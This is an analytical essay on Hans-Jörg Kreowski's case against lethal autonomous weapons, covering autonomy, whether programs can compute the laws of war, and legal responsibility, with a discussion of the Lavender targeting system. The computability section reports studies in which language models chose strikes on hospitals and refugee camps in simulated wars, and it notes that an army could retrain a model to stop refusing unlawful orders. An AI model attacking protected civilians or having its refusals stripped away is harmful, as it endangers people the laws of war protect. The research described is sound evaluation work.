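# Hans-Jörg Kreowski's arguments against lethal autonomous weapons

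## Autonomy: Kreowski, FIfF and what it means to call a weapon autonomous

Hans-Jörg Kreowski is a retired professor of theoretical computer science at the University of Bremen. Since at least 2011 he has argued in German-language articles, talks and open letters that weapons programmed to select and kill people cannot obey the laws of war, and that states should ban them. He wrote some of these texts alone and some with a regular co-author, Aaron Lye. Others came from FIfF, a German association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility, or from wider groups of signatories.

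Much of Kreowski's argument depends on the word "autonomous". He thinks engineers and armed forces who call weapons autonomous imply that the weapons have a quality no machine has. In his view, these weapons simply run programs that people wrote, with the usual weaknesses of programs.

### Kreowski and FIfF

FIfF is short for Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung. About 250 computer professionals founded it in Bonn on 2 June 1984, according to *40 Jahre FIfF* (2024), the anniversary issue of its journal, FIfF-Kommunikation. By then, NATO had decided to station nuclear-armed medium-range missiles in West Germany, and millions of people had protested.

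The founders also worried about automatic early-warning systems. *Künstliche Intelligenz zieht in den Krieg* (Kreowski and Lye, 2021) names the systems' expected use in Europe as a main reason for founding FIfF. These systems use computers to detect a nuclear attack early enough for the attacked side to launch its own missiles before the enemy's land. *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (Bläsius and Siekmann, 2021) explains that people have only a few minutes to assess an alarm, so a false one could set off a nuclear war by accident. Computer scientists knew from their own work how many faults large software systems contain. In the summer of 1983, a year before FIfF was founded, some of them launched an appeal titled "Computer scientists warn of programmed nuclear war".

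Kreowski was involved in FIfF from the start. Streibl (2009) records in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V.* that he reported on the founding in FIfF's first newsletter, sat on the board from 1993 to 1997 and returned as chair in 2003. He gave up the chair in 2009 and was still a board member in 2024. Hügel recalls in *Ein FIfFiger Informatiker*, a tribute for Kreowski's sixtieth birthday, that he publicly opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. Kreowski's talk at FIfF's 1986 conference, printed as *Informatik und Militär* (Kreowski 1987), opens with an invented radio bulletin about the onboard computers of seven American battle stations.

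Christiane Floyd, FIfF's first chair, wrote in the anniversary issue that the association objected to the misuse of information technology and to misguided claims about what it can do, but never opposed technical innovation as such. Kreowski objects to the word "autonomous" as a misguided claim of this kind.

### The weapons and the rules of war

An armed drone is an unmanned vehicle that carries weapons. It usually flies, though some versions operate on land or water. Its onboard computer processes sensor data and sends the results to a command station, where a person orders each strike. By contrast, once someone has activated a lethal autonomous weapons system, it selects and attacks human targets without a further human decision.

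To explain why armed forces want unmanned weapons, Kreowski draws mostly on the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, a 160-page plan for 2013 to 2038. In *Unbemannte Waffensysteme*, Kreowski (2015) goes through its three catchwords: dull, dirty and dangerous. A machine can observe a scene for days without losing concentration. It can work in areas with biological, chemical or nuclear contamination. Its owners can risk it under fire because at worst they lose equipment. Kreowski objects that the danger only moves elsewhere, since the enemy still faces it and suicide bombers blow themselves up in one place while unmanned systems shoot in another.

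The roadmap's other theme is cost. Unmanned vehicles cost less than crewed ones because they are smaller and lighter and carry less armour. But nearly all of them still need staff to analyse the data, steer and fire, so remote control keeps pilots out of danger without saving their salaries. Kreowski writes that developing autonomous weapons has top priority because personnel costs take up so much of the Pentagon's budget.

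That explanation is probably too narrow. TAB's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a short summary from the German parliament's office of technology assessment, gives two military reasons for autonomy that are unrelated to wages. An autonomous weapon needs no radio link to a base, and it reacts faster because it doesn't have to wait for data to travel or for an operator to decide. Kreowski noted in the same 2015 article how heavily drones depend on their communication links, but he did not connect this with the push for autonomy. He also thought then that drones were usable only where the other side had no air defence. The war in Ukraine has since shown otherwise, and Kreowski and Lye acknowledge in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Dienst des Militärs* that armed drones now play a part when two armies fight each other, and that some are likely to get through if many attack at once.

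The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, govern conduct once fighting has begun. Kreowski's word for them is *Kriegsvölkerrecht*. In a Berlin talk of December 2018, Kreowski (2018), in *Wie autonom sind sogenannte autonome Waffensysteme*, listed the rules he relies on, citing the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Convention as examples:

- Soldiers may fight only people who take part in the hostilities. Attacks on civilians are forbidden.
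- They must protect victims, the defenceless and bystanders.
- They must keep their use of force proportionate.
- They must spare cultural property.

He added that courts can try people who break these rules as war criminals. TAB defines proportionality more exactly than he does, as the rule that harm to civilians and civilian objects must not be excessive in relation to the direct military benefit. TAB also includes a rule of precaution, missing from Kreowski's list, that an attacker must choose the means that harms civilians least.

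None of these rules mentions autonomy, and Kreowski thinks a weapon can be unlawful even when a human operates it. He regards most American drone strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia as war crimes, although people ordered them. One of his reasons is the use of "signature strikes", in which operators killed people because their appearance or behaviour matched a checklist.

### Two meanings of one word

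Kreowski discusses autonomy most fully in Kreowski (2018), *Autonomie in technischen Systemen*, an essay that began as a lecture in December 2015. He starts from Immanuel Kant, for whom only a free and rational being can have autonomy. Such a being determines for itself how to act, and it does so by the categorical imperative, which requires it to act only on a principle that it could also want to be a general law. Kreowski says that psychology and education use the word in a similar way, and that political scientists call a state autonomous if it makes, executes and adjudicates its own laws.

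He contrasts this with the definition by Williams and Scharre, who edited a 2015 NATO volume on autonomous systems. They define an autonomous system as one that combines sensing, analysis, communication, planning and decision-making to reach given goals in a changing environment, where several actions may be open to it at any moment. Kreowski considers this definition typical of the technical literature.

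The important word in it is "given". Kant's autonomous person makes the law they follow. The system in the NATO volume may choose its route, its timing and perhaps its target, but someone else has set the goal and the standard for judging which option is better.

Many people call animals autonomous too, and engineers like to cite ant colonies or flocks of birds as their models. Kreowski finds the analogy superficial. The mechanisms behind autonomy in living things are largely unexplained, whereas people deliberately build the mechanisms in machines, within the limits of what an algorithm can do. Systems that look alike from the outside may have almost nothing in common internally. In the Berlin talk, he added that nobody can currently check whether the likeness goes deeper.

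Kreowski finds "technical autonomy" and "machine autonomy" quite understandable as names, since engineers often borrow a familiar term for something new that resembles the old thing. He objects when people forget or hide that the term is borrowed. He writes that this is misleading and happens often, "partly without thinking, partly on purpose". He is harsher in the slides of the Berlin talk, where he says that many developers of autonomous systems, and even more of their promoters, ignore the difference between the two meanings or deliberately blur it.

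### What autonomy amounts to in a program

Kreowski knows the technical sense of autonomy from his own research. From 2004 to 2011, the University of Bremen ran a large logistics project in which goods, vehicles and other parts of a transport system were to coordinate themselves without a central controller. His group contributed a formal model of what it called autonomous units. The model is entirely civilian, and it shows what is left of the idea of autonomy when it is defined precisely.

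A community of autonomous units has an initial environment, a set of units, a cooperation condition and a goal. Each unit has its own rules and a control condition. The environment is a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Rules change the graph locally, and the conditions and the goal are logical formulas. A process starts with the initial graph and runs, rule by rule, until the graph satisfies the goal.

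Two delivery vans can illustrate this (the example is not Kreowski's). Roads connect a junction B to a depot A and two villages, C and D. Van 1 is at A with a parcel for C, and van 2 is at D with a parcel for A.

| Part of the model | In the example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The places and roads, with the current positions of vans and parcels |
| Rules of each van | Drive to a neighbouring place if no van stands there; hand over a parcel at its address |
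| Control condition of each van | Hand over before driving; drive only if this brings the parcel closer to its address |
| Cooperation condition | The vans take turns, van 1 first; a van with no permitted step passes |
| Goal | No undelivered parcels |

Van 1 drives to B. Van 2 also needs to go to B, but B is full, so it passes its turn. Van 1 goes on to C, which frees the junction, and van 2 drives to B. Van 1 hands over its parcel. Van 2 continues to A and hands over the other parcel on its next turn. The graph now satisfies the goal.

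Kreowski explains that autonomy in this model means each unit can apply its rules whenever they fit, without direct influence from the others. Units can still influence each other indirectly by changing the environment, which affects which rules another unit can apply. Van 1, for example, influenced van 2 only by being in its way.

If van 2 begins instead, it drives to B. Van 1, at A, can only drive to B, which van 2 now blocks, so it passes. Van 2's only permitted step leads to A, where van 1 stands, so it passes too, and neither van moves again. A human driver in van 2 would back up into D, the empty village next to the junction, and let van 1 through to C. Van 2 cannot do this because the control condition forbids any drive that takes a parcel further from its address. Nothing in the model lets a van set that condition aside, though the person who wrote it could quickly fix it.

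In Kreowski's account, an autonomous weapon is the same kind of thing as an example on paper, but with far more rules and much worse sensors. It executes decision procedures that people programmed, so he holds that the decision to kill is made in the programming, before the weapon reaches a battlefield.

Kreowski and Lye report that most autonomous systems in NATO forces follow explicit rules, which fits this picture. Their examples include the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which have modes for detecting and attacking incoming threats without human approval. Systems that learn fit the picture less well. Grünwald and Kehl (2020), in *Autonome Waffensysteme*, the full report behind TAB's summary, describe machines with a stored model of the world, a reward function that scores how far a desired state has been reached, and a component that generates possible actions and compares their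 scores. Their designers need not foresee every situation. Kreowski allows for learning in his essay, where he writes that components may change their own rules if this looks more promising by criteria someone set beforehand. People still set the criteria, but they no longer write each rule and may be unable to say in advance what the machine will do, so "people programmed it" describes such a system less well than it describes the vans.

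### What the distinction proves

Military definitions often use "autonomous" only in the technical sense. In 2012 the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Neither the Department nor Williams and Scharre attribute freedom or reason in Kant's sense to such weapons, so the charge of misleading language does not hold against them.

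It has more force elsewhere. In 2017 the same department used the vocabulary of minds when it defined autonomy through an entity's "knowledge and understanding of the world, itself, and the situation". In the roadmap, research on the subject appears under "Autonomy and Cognitive Behavior". The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Kreowski criticises in both texts, presents an artificial conscience as a future possibility. These examples show that the inflated language exists. Kreowski also claims that people inflate it on purpose, but he offers this as his own assessment and does not name anyone who did so or show how he knows.

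Grünwald and Kehl draw the same distinction as Kreowski, but without the accusation. They separate Kant's autonomy, which makes a person the author of their acts and answerable for them, from operational autonomy, which only requires a system to be able to act in a complex environment without constant supervision. They call the gap between the two unbridgeable. They also warn that "act", "decide", "intelligence" and "learn" bring human associations into talk about machines, even unintentionally, but they keep the words because everyone in the field uses them.

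One of Grünwald and Kehl's findings fits poorly with Kreowski's suspicion. Military and security experts increasingly avoid the term "autonomous weapon", partly because the public dislikes killer robots, and speak instead of partly autonomous functions or "human-machine teaming". If anyone is choosing these terms for effect, it is to make the machines sound *less* independent than they are. Grünwald and Kehl are also unconvinced by the American category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, because such a weapon would technically have everything it needs to work with full autonomy. Kreowski and Lye similarly write that an armed drone can be made autonomous with a software update, which may already be present but unused in various systems.

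Setting Kant aside still leaves open which weapons are autonomous in the technical sense. Taken literally, "works without outside intervention" covers a landmine, which explodes when enough weight presses on it. It also covers the Israeli drone Harpy, in service for many years, which flies over an area, searches for radar signals of a specified type and dives into the source. Many experts call Harpy automated rather than autonomous because its program is fairly rigid. Grünwald and Kehl reserve "autonomous" for weapons that can respond purposefully to unforeseen events in a complex environment, and judged in 2020 that none existed. Any treaty has to draw a line between automated and autonomous weapons, and Kreowski's distinction doesn't help with that.

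It does support the claim that if a weapon has only technical autonomy, nobody can hand a moral decision over to it, and "the machine decided" doesn't answer the question of who killed someone. This criticism also applies to opponents of the weapons. Kreowski himself says that the decision over life and death is left to autonomous machines, using "decide" in the human sense just as the promoters do. He corrects this soon afterwards by tracing the decision back to the programmers.

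The distinction cannot show that an autonomous weapon would break the laws of war. A missile needs no free will to hit a warship, and a program that reliably told soldiers from civilians would be useful whether or not it understood what a civilian is. Kreowski partly addresses this with a principle from the end of his essay, that people cannot rebuild what they do not understand. The principle is reasonable when applied to human autonomy, though he concedes that a technical version of it may be possible one day, but it is doubtful when applied to abilities. Kreowski and Lye themselves note that neural networks trained on huge amounts of data have brought speech and image processing to a high level, and nobody first had to work out how a brain produces a thought. To show that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war because it is not autonomous in Kant's sense, Kreowski needs a separate argument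 that applying those laws requires more than a program can compute correctly and in time.

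## Computability: whether a program can follow ethics and the laws of war

Kreowski made that argument in 2011, against the roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin argued that armed robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He proposed an "ethical governor", software in the weapon that checks each planned attack against coded rules and blocks any that breaks one. In *Gehören Killerroboter vor ein Kriegsgericht?* (2011), Kreowski picks out two of Arkin's reasons, that robots never panic and that they can judge an order and refuse it whatever the consequences.

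Arkin compares robots with soldiers. Frightened, exhausted or angry soldiers do commit war crimes, and he would consider a robot that committed fewer an improvement, even if it still made mistakes. Kreowski instead asks whether the program could be correct.

### From Turing machines to the laws of war

Kreowski argues that any limits of programs also limit an autonomous weapon, because the weapon only runs programs that people wrote. He bases these limits on Turing's thesis of 1936, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any program on any computer can. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols one at a time by fixed rules, and Kreowski likens it to a bookkeeper. It provably cannot solve some problems, and if the thesis is right, no other computer can solve them either. Kreowski sees much in favor of the thesis and hardly anything against it.

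Kreowski then lists what might be wrong with a program for ethical behaviour:

- It could be impossible to write, because ethical behaviour is not computable.
- It could be so opaque that nobody understands it.
- It could need too much time or memory.
- It could be unreliable.
- It could be possible in principle, but nobody knows how to write it.
- It could lack any proof that it works correctly, now and for good.

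The laws of war exist only in natural language, have no unique interpretation, and are not precise instructions. So Kreowski calls it hopeless to turn them into a program that does what it should. He concludes that autonomous weapons cannot follow ethical principles or obey the laws of war.

That conclusion is stronger than the list, which contains only possibilities. Kreowski says only that he wouldn't be surprised if ethical behaviour proved uncomputable. In the slides of his 2018 Berlin talk, he first states flatly that ethics is not computable. A few slides later he writes that it is unclear which item on the list applies and that uncomputability seems likely to him, and he ends by calling autonomous weapons "hardly" capable of ethical behaviour. His premises support the more cautious claim that nobody should rely on a program to obey the laws of war, because nobody has shown that one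 can. That may be reason enough to keep such weapons off the battlefield, but without a proof of uncomputability, someone could still show later that a program can obey those laws.

### A proof, and how far it reaches

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives such a proof for one invented case. An engineer with a criminal past has programmed the controls of a railway switch. She may have reformed, or she may have hidden code that will one day send a trolley into a group of workers. She hands over the complete source code, and a robot must decide whether to release her or keep her in custody. Although one choice is clearly right and the robot has all the information it needs, no program can make the right choice every time.

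The reason is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. Then someone could write a program D that takes any program as its input and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. When D is given its own code, H's answer about D is therefore wrong, so H cannot exist. Englert and colleagues show that no program can always find out whether a suspicious piece of code will ever run, even if the engineer guarantees that her software finishes quickly.

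A weapon that has to tell a soldier from a farmer on a battlefield faces a very different problem from the one in the proof, because it doesn't need to predict what an arbitrary program will do on every possible input. The proof also allows for a program that is right in most cases, or one that never frees a guilty engineer because it detains everyone it is unsure about. Englert and colleagues expressly do not claim that a human guard would do better, a claim Kreowski would need against Arkin.

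*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a more general lesson from the halting problem, that a machine cannot determine in advance whether it will find an answer or search forever. This limit is real, but a weapon could have a timer that makes it hold fire if there is no answer after two seconds, and holding fire seldom breaks the laws of war.

Kreowski's point about missing proofs is more practical. Programmers have proved some programs correct, including seL4, the core of an operating system. But such a proof shows only that a program matches an exact description of what it should do. Kreowski notes in his slides that testing, simulation and verification all need a model to compare the program with, and that for ethics there are only informal descriptions. For example, nobody has an exact description, in terms of sensor data, of a civilian who is taking no part in the fighting.

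### Route planning and killing "heuristically"

In his 2018 essay on autonomy, Kreowski added that a program may be able to solve a problem, but not in time. Almost all planning and optimisation problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method is both exact and fast in every case. His examples include route planning, target search and scheduling, which an autonomous system has to do constantly.

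He gives no figures, but they can be worked out for route planning, where a drone has to visit a number of places and return by the shortest route. In *Algorithmen für komplexe Probleme*, Näher counts (n − 1)! possible round trips for n places, that is, 1 · 2 · 3 · … · (n − 1). Four places allow six trips. Twenty allow about 1.2 × 10¹⁷, or 6 × 10¹⁶ if the direction doesn't matter. A computer that checked a billion trips per second would need almost two years for the smaller number. For 30 places, again ignoring direction, it would need roughly 10,000 times the age of the universe.

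Kreowski describes three usual ways out:

- Programmers hope that the worst case is rare.
- They break off the calculation when it takes too long and try something else.
- They use a heuristic, a fast method whose result usually differs from the correct one by an unknown amount.

He thinks none of these is good enough where errors are unacceptable. In Berlin he said autonomous weapons will therefore probably kill "heuristically" and "approximately".

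But a good route planner doesn't check every trip. A method from 1962 builds the shortest trip from the shortest routes through smaller sets of places. For each set, and each place in it where the drone might stop last, the method keeps only the shortest route that visits the whole set and ends there, because a longer one can't be part of the best trip. For 20 places this takes at most about 20² · 2²⁰ steps, or some 400 million, so a laptop can find the exact answer in seconds.

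The work still roughly doubles with each added place, so mathematicians found other methods for large cases. In 1998 a team found the shortest round trip through 13,509 places in the United States, using about ten years of computing time. In 1999 Grötschel and Padberg observed in *Die optimierte Odyssee* that new methods were finding the provably best solution increasingly often. In 2006 a larger team solved a case with 85,900 points.

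NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so typical cases may be easier to solve. Kreowski could reply that handling typical cases isn't enough when an error can kill someone.

That reply is not strong, because errors in planning are mostly not errors about whom to kill. A heuristic may return a route that is two per cent too long, so the drone burns more fuel. A program that mistakes a farmer for a soldier usually has too little information or interprets it wrongly, and unlimited computing time wouldn't necessarily help. The rule of precaution is closer to an optimisation problem, since attackers must choose the means that harms civilians least. But the law requires feasible precautions, not a mathematical optimum, and human staff officers don't calculate the optimum either.

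In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), Stenseke carried out in detail the kind of analysis that Kreowski only sketches. Stenseke examined problems that arise when judging actions by their outcomes, by rules or by the character of the person acting. Most were intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them grows exponentially or faster with the size of the problem, and some were not computable at all. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He also thinks that similar limits may constrain human morality, and that machines, like people, may have to settle for "good enough", which is all that Arkin promised.

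### Traffic law as a test case

The 2018 essay also raises questions about driverless cars that have since been tested in practice. Kreowski asked whether the cars could know and correctly apply traffic law, and whether traffic law was computable at all. He also asked whether they could recognise dirty, hidden or bent signs, and how they would react where human drivers act by intuition and anticipation. He considered these questions largely unresolved and driverless cars still at an early experimental stage.

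The American company Waymo now runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, and nobody had to settle whether traffic law is computable before it could launch. By the company's own analyses, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers.

Driverless cars still have trouble where the usual rules of the road are suspended, such as at roadworks or when police direct traffic. Kreowski had asked about such situations, in which a human driver sees at once what the police want.

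Arkin has no figures for weapons comparable to Waymo's crash figures, though he could cite those as a model for his own claim that the machine makes mistakes, some of them stupid, and still does less harm than people. Waymo could count crashes over many millions of miles, on roads where nearly everyone else also wants to avoid a collision. In war, the enemy tries to deceive the weapon's sensors, and it is often unclear after an attack who the dead were.

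### Laws that lawyers read differently

Lawyers disagree about how to interpret individual provisions of the laws of war, so Kreowski asks how weapon makers could build correct solutions into their programs. In his slides, he adds that these laws are incomplete and contain contradictions.

In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview by Reisener and Lehr (2012), the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave an example of conflicting rules from Arkin's own book. Arkin wanted to program robots with rules of engagement, the military orders that set out when troops may fire, and he quoted those for Kosovo. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another, as Matthias reads it, makes any aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target if the enemy's civil aviation authority controls it, which would include airliners. A program that applied both rules literally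 would have contradictory instructions.

A pilot with the same two rules can read one in light of the other and leave the airliner alone. If a law needed a single reading before anyone could follow it, soldiers couldn't obey the laws of war either. Trained people also misapply the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant had influenced the judges but did not influence GPT-4o, which followed precedent.

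Posner doesn't conclude that machines should replace judges. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students apply rules as rigidly as the machines do, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. In a close case, he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

Kreowski's legal argument depends on the premise that a program, unlike a person, needs precise instructions. In 2011 this was a fair description of most programming. Kreowski and Lye relied on it again in 2021, when they wrote that AI can do only what formal rules can model, and that war is neither a sum nor a game like chess. Language models such as GPT-4o have since weakened this premise. Every step of their calculation follows formal rules, but they learn from huge amounts of text, so nobody has to write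 rules for reading a treaty. They can take the laws of war as input in their original wording.

### How language models apply the laws of war

Language models can answer most questions about the rules correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turned American military texts on the laws of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions and tested 21 models on them. The best, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, answered 95.4% correctly, and the weakest 81.1%. One question, for example, describes an attack on a significant target that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without judging whether 15 deaths are excessive, which a commander would have to decide.

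*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that decision. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names and had nine models draw up plans of action. Three of the tested models then graded the plans against checklists that three experts in military law had derived from the legal principles. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the decisions that tested legal compliance, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation.

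Small models did far worse, with compliance of 31% to 38.5%. Their results matter because a weapon without a radio link must carry its own computer. On a laptop, they took about half a minute per decision. Compressing them made them somewhat faster, but compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%. Kreowski's worry about computing time therefore has some basis, though the delay comes from limited hardware, not NP-hardness. The tests date from January and February 2026, and newer small models may well do better.

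Li and colleagues also checked the grading on 27 scenarios. With the checklists, the grading models agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time. When the models had to judge legality without them, agreement fell to 71.1%, and the models found violations in a fifth of the lawful plans. Experts can evidently write down a good part of what Kreowski thought hopeless to program, but the models did much better when people had done this work first.

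Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee acting on it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models play six nations in 90 runs of a simulated air war, each lasting 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini-2.5 chose at least one purely civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 such strikes per run, out of up to 252 actions, but even a low rate matters in a war, which involves a great many actions. These experiments don't refute Kreowski's points about unreliability, opacity and missing proof. GPT-4o attacked civilians even though it had shared first place on the legal questions of Johns and colleagues, and nobody can yet prove that a model of this kind won't choose to strike a hospital.

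The evidence on refusing orders is mixed as well. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites a test by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 requests designed to elicit violations of the laws of war. Most models refused more than 90% of them. This is better than Matthias expected in 2012, when he warned that killer robots would have carried out every immoral order the Nazis gave, whereas some of their soldiers refused. However, models don't always refuse for legal reasons. Li and colleagues tested nine models, and the three commercial ones refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine refused equally violent scenarios from the post-Soviet region. An army with full access to a model could also retrain it to stop refusing.

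Bad information harmed the plans most. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical details with conflicting reports, the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models tended to pick one version arbitrarily and ignore the contradiction. The score measures tactics, not legality, but a plan based on the wrong report can easily be wrong about who is in a building. The models were also given a written description of the scene, whereas a weapon would have to work it out from its sensors. Arkin's comparison depends on whether soldiers would have done better with the same reports, which is unknown because Li and colleagues didn't test any soldiers.

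## Responsibility: who decides and who answers when a machine kills

Even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would sometimes kill people whom the laws of war protect. When a soldier does that, a court can ask what he saw and what he meant to do. Kreowski thinks a court can ask people similar questions when a machine kills, because people still made the decision, just earlier.

Kreowski places that decision in the programming of the weapon, and he adds in the slides of his Berlin talk that this makes the decision much harder to control. He doesn't explain why, but one reason is that a programmer, unlike a soldier facing one person, decides about everyone who will ever match a description, in places the programmer has never seen. In *Kampfroboter*, the computer scientist Lübbecke (2019) mentions a child who picks up a rifle. A soldier may notice that it is a child and hold fire,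 but a programmer has to think of this case beforehand, and any mistake goes into every copy of the weapon.

People also make decisions when they deploy a weapon, not only when they develop it. A program that fires on anyone with a rifle kills shepherds only if an officer releases it where shepherds carry rifles. Kreowski compared autonomous weapons to landmines in 2011. The maker of a mine determines what sets it off, and whoever buries it on the path to a well determines who is likely to die. Developers and commanders of an autonomous weapon share the decision in much the same way.

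### Lavender and systems that learn

It is less clear what the developers have decided when a system learns from examples. *Targeted ?* (2024), a statement FIfF issued with two other German peace groups, concedes that even specialists cannot explain the inner workings of deep learning, the method behind most current AI.

The statement concerns Lavender, a system with which the Israeli army marked suspected militants in Gaza. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since people ordered the strikes. Most of what the public knows about its use comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. According to his sources:

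- Lavender marked up to 37,000 people.
- Officers checked several hundred of its targets at random and found about 90% of them correct.
- The wrongly marked included relatives and neighbours of militants, police officers, and people who had a militant's nickname or old phone.
- In the first weeks of the war, the army accepted 5 to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking target and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.
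- It often bombed the targets at home at night, with their families.

Some sources said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that it was a man. The army disputed this account, telling The Guardian that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Marischka, writing for one of the groups behind the statement, reports that Israel was still identifying and bombing almost 300 new targets a day in December 2023, a pace that leaves some doubt about how thorough these examinations were. The 90% figure is also doubtful. FIfF and its partners point out that outsiders don't know how the officers made their check or which legal standard they applied, so the figure shows only what the army found tolerable.

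If Abraham's sources are right, people still decided a good deal in advance. The army chose to add data on ordinary Hamas fighters and civil administration employees to the training examples, and Lavender then marked people who resembled them, without anyone having to write a rule to target clerks. People also accepted the error rate, which would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked people if it held for the whole list. Kreowski's claim still holds in a weaker form. The people behind such a system can know roughly how many of its targets will be wrong without knowing which ones or why.

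Kreowski condemned the system in FIfF-Kommunikation (2025) as an example of how cruelly and perversely armies can use AI. He writes that the army accepted up to 100 further deaths but omits that Abraham's sources gave this figure only for senior commanders. Rainer Rehak of FIfF goes further in *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (2026), arguing that the term "AI-enabled targeted killing" is misleading because it conceals the actual goal of such systems, which is to harm civilians. If Rehak is right, the quality of the software hardly matters, and whoever set the goal is to blame. FIfF and its partners were more cautious in 2024, when they wrote that parts of the army knowingly accepted many civilian deaths. The difference between accepting civilian deaths and intending to harm civilians could decide a criminal case.

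### Who belongs before a court

In the title of his 2011 article, Kreowski asks whether killer robots belong before a war crimes court, a question he ends by calling rhetorical. He argues that the commanders who use such weapons will commit the war crimes, as they already do with armed drones. He does not acquit the developers and programmers either, "for they will know what they are doing", and calls both developers and commanders potential murderers. By 2018, he was more careful and wrote that developers and users risk charges as war criminals.

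Kreowski's later wording is easier to defend than his 2011 argument that any use of these weapons would almost inevitably break the laws of war and so be a war crime. Most lawyers reject the premise that using them would almost inevitably break those laws. Dederer (2018), in *Letale Autonome Waffensysteme (LAWS)*, reports the prevailing view that such weapons are generally not unlawful in themselves and that their legality depends on the law governing their use. A court would therefore look at the particular attack and at what the accused knew.

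Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Carelessness is usually not enough. In 2009, the German colonel Georg Klein had American jets bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, killing many civilians. Federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had been convinced that only insurgents were there. A commander who trusted the manufacturer's test results for an autonomous weapon could defend himself in the same way.

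Command responsibility sets a lower standard, making military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to act. But it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. An officer who carelessly releases a poorly tested weapon may therefore be liable under neither rule. He can hardly plead ignorance, though, if he sends it out again after watching it hit civilians for three days. The use of Lavender, given its reported error rate, falls between these cases. Any single target was probably correct, but over thousands of strikes some were almost certain to be wrong, and it is unsettled whether knowing this amounts to intent.

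Although suppliers can be guilty of war crimes, Kreowski's refusal to acquit developers goes too far as a statement of law. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz, and his deputy Karl Weinbacher to death because they knew what the SS was doing with it. The court acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, who had no influence over the deliveries. Most programmers are more like Drosihn than Tesch. They rarely know of a particular crime in advance, and under the Rome Statute, someone who supplies the means for a crime is generally liable only if they did so to make the crime easier to commit.

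*Informatiker:innen für Frieden*, FIfF's 2024 memorandum for its fortieth anniversary, demands that states classify "targeted" killing with AI support as a war crime, including attacks on individuals and all the more so if other civilians die. This would remove much of the difficulty of proving intent, because prosecutors would mainly have to show that the accused had knowingly used such a system to kill. It would also forbid killings that are lawful today. According to Becker's (2020) slides for the German defence ministry's debate on armed drones, a lawful targeted killing requires that the use of force itself be lawful and that the target be a combatant. Under FIfF's proposal, an officer who used AI to find an enemy general and killed only him would be a war criminal, even though the same killing would not be a war crime if the officer had found him with binoculars. The conduct of the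 war in Gaza is not a good enough reason for such a rule, because existing law may already forbid much of that conduct if Abraham's sources are right.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In 2007, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a truly autonomous weapon does. He thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers cannot predict the machine's choices, and may have warned the buyers about this. The commander cannot control those choices. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

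Lübbecke came to the same conclusion in FIfF's journal, after also considering the manufacturer, the buyers and the president as commander-in-chief. He also describes the nearest thing to punishing a robot. Arkin, whose "ethical governor" Kreowski had attacked, proposed with a colleague that the robot keep a running score called "guilt", which rises with the harm the robot does to civilians. Above certain thresholds, the robot would lose the use of some of its weapons and eventually all of them. That may be a useful safety device, but it doesn't hold anyone responsible for the deaths.

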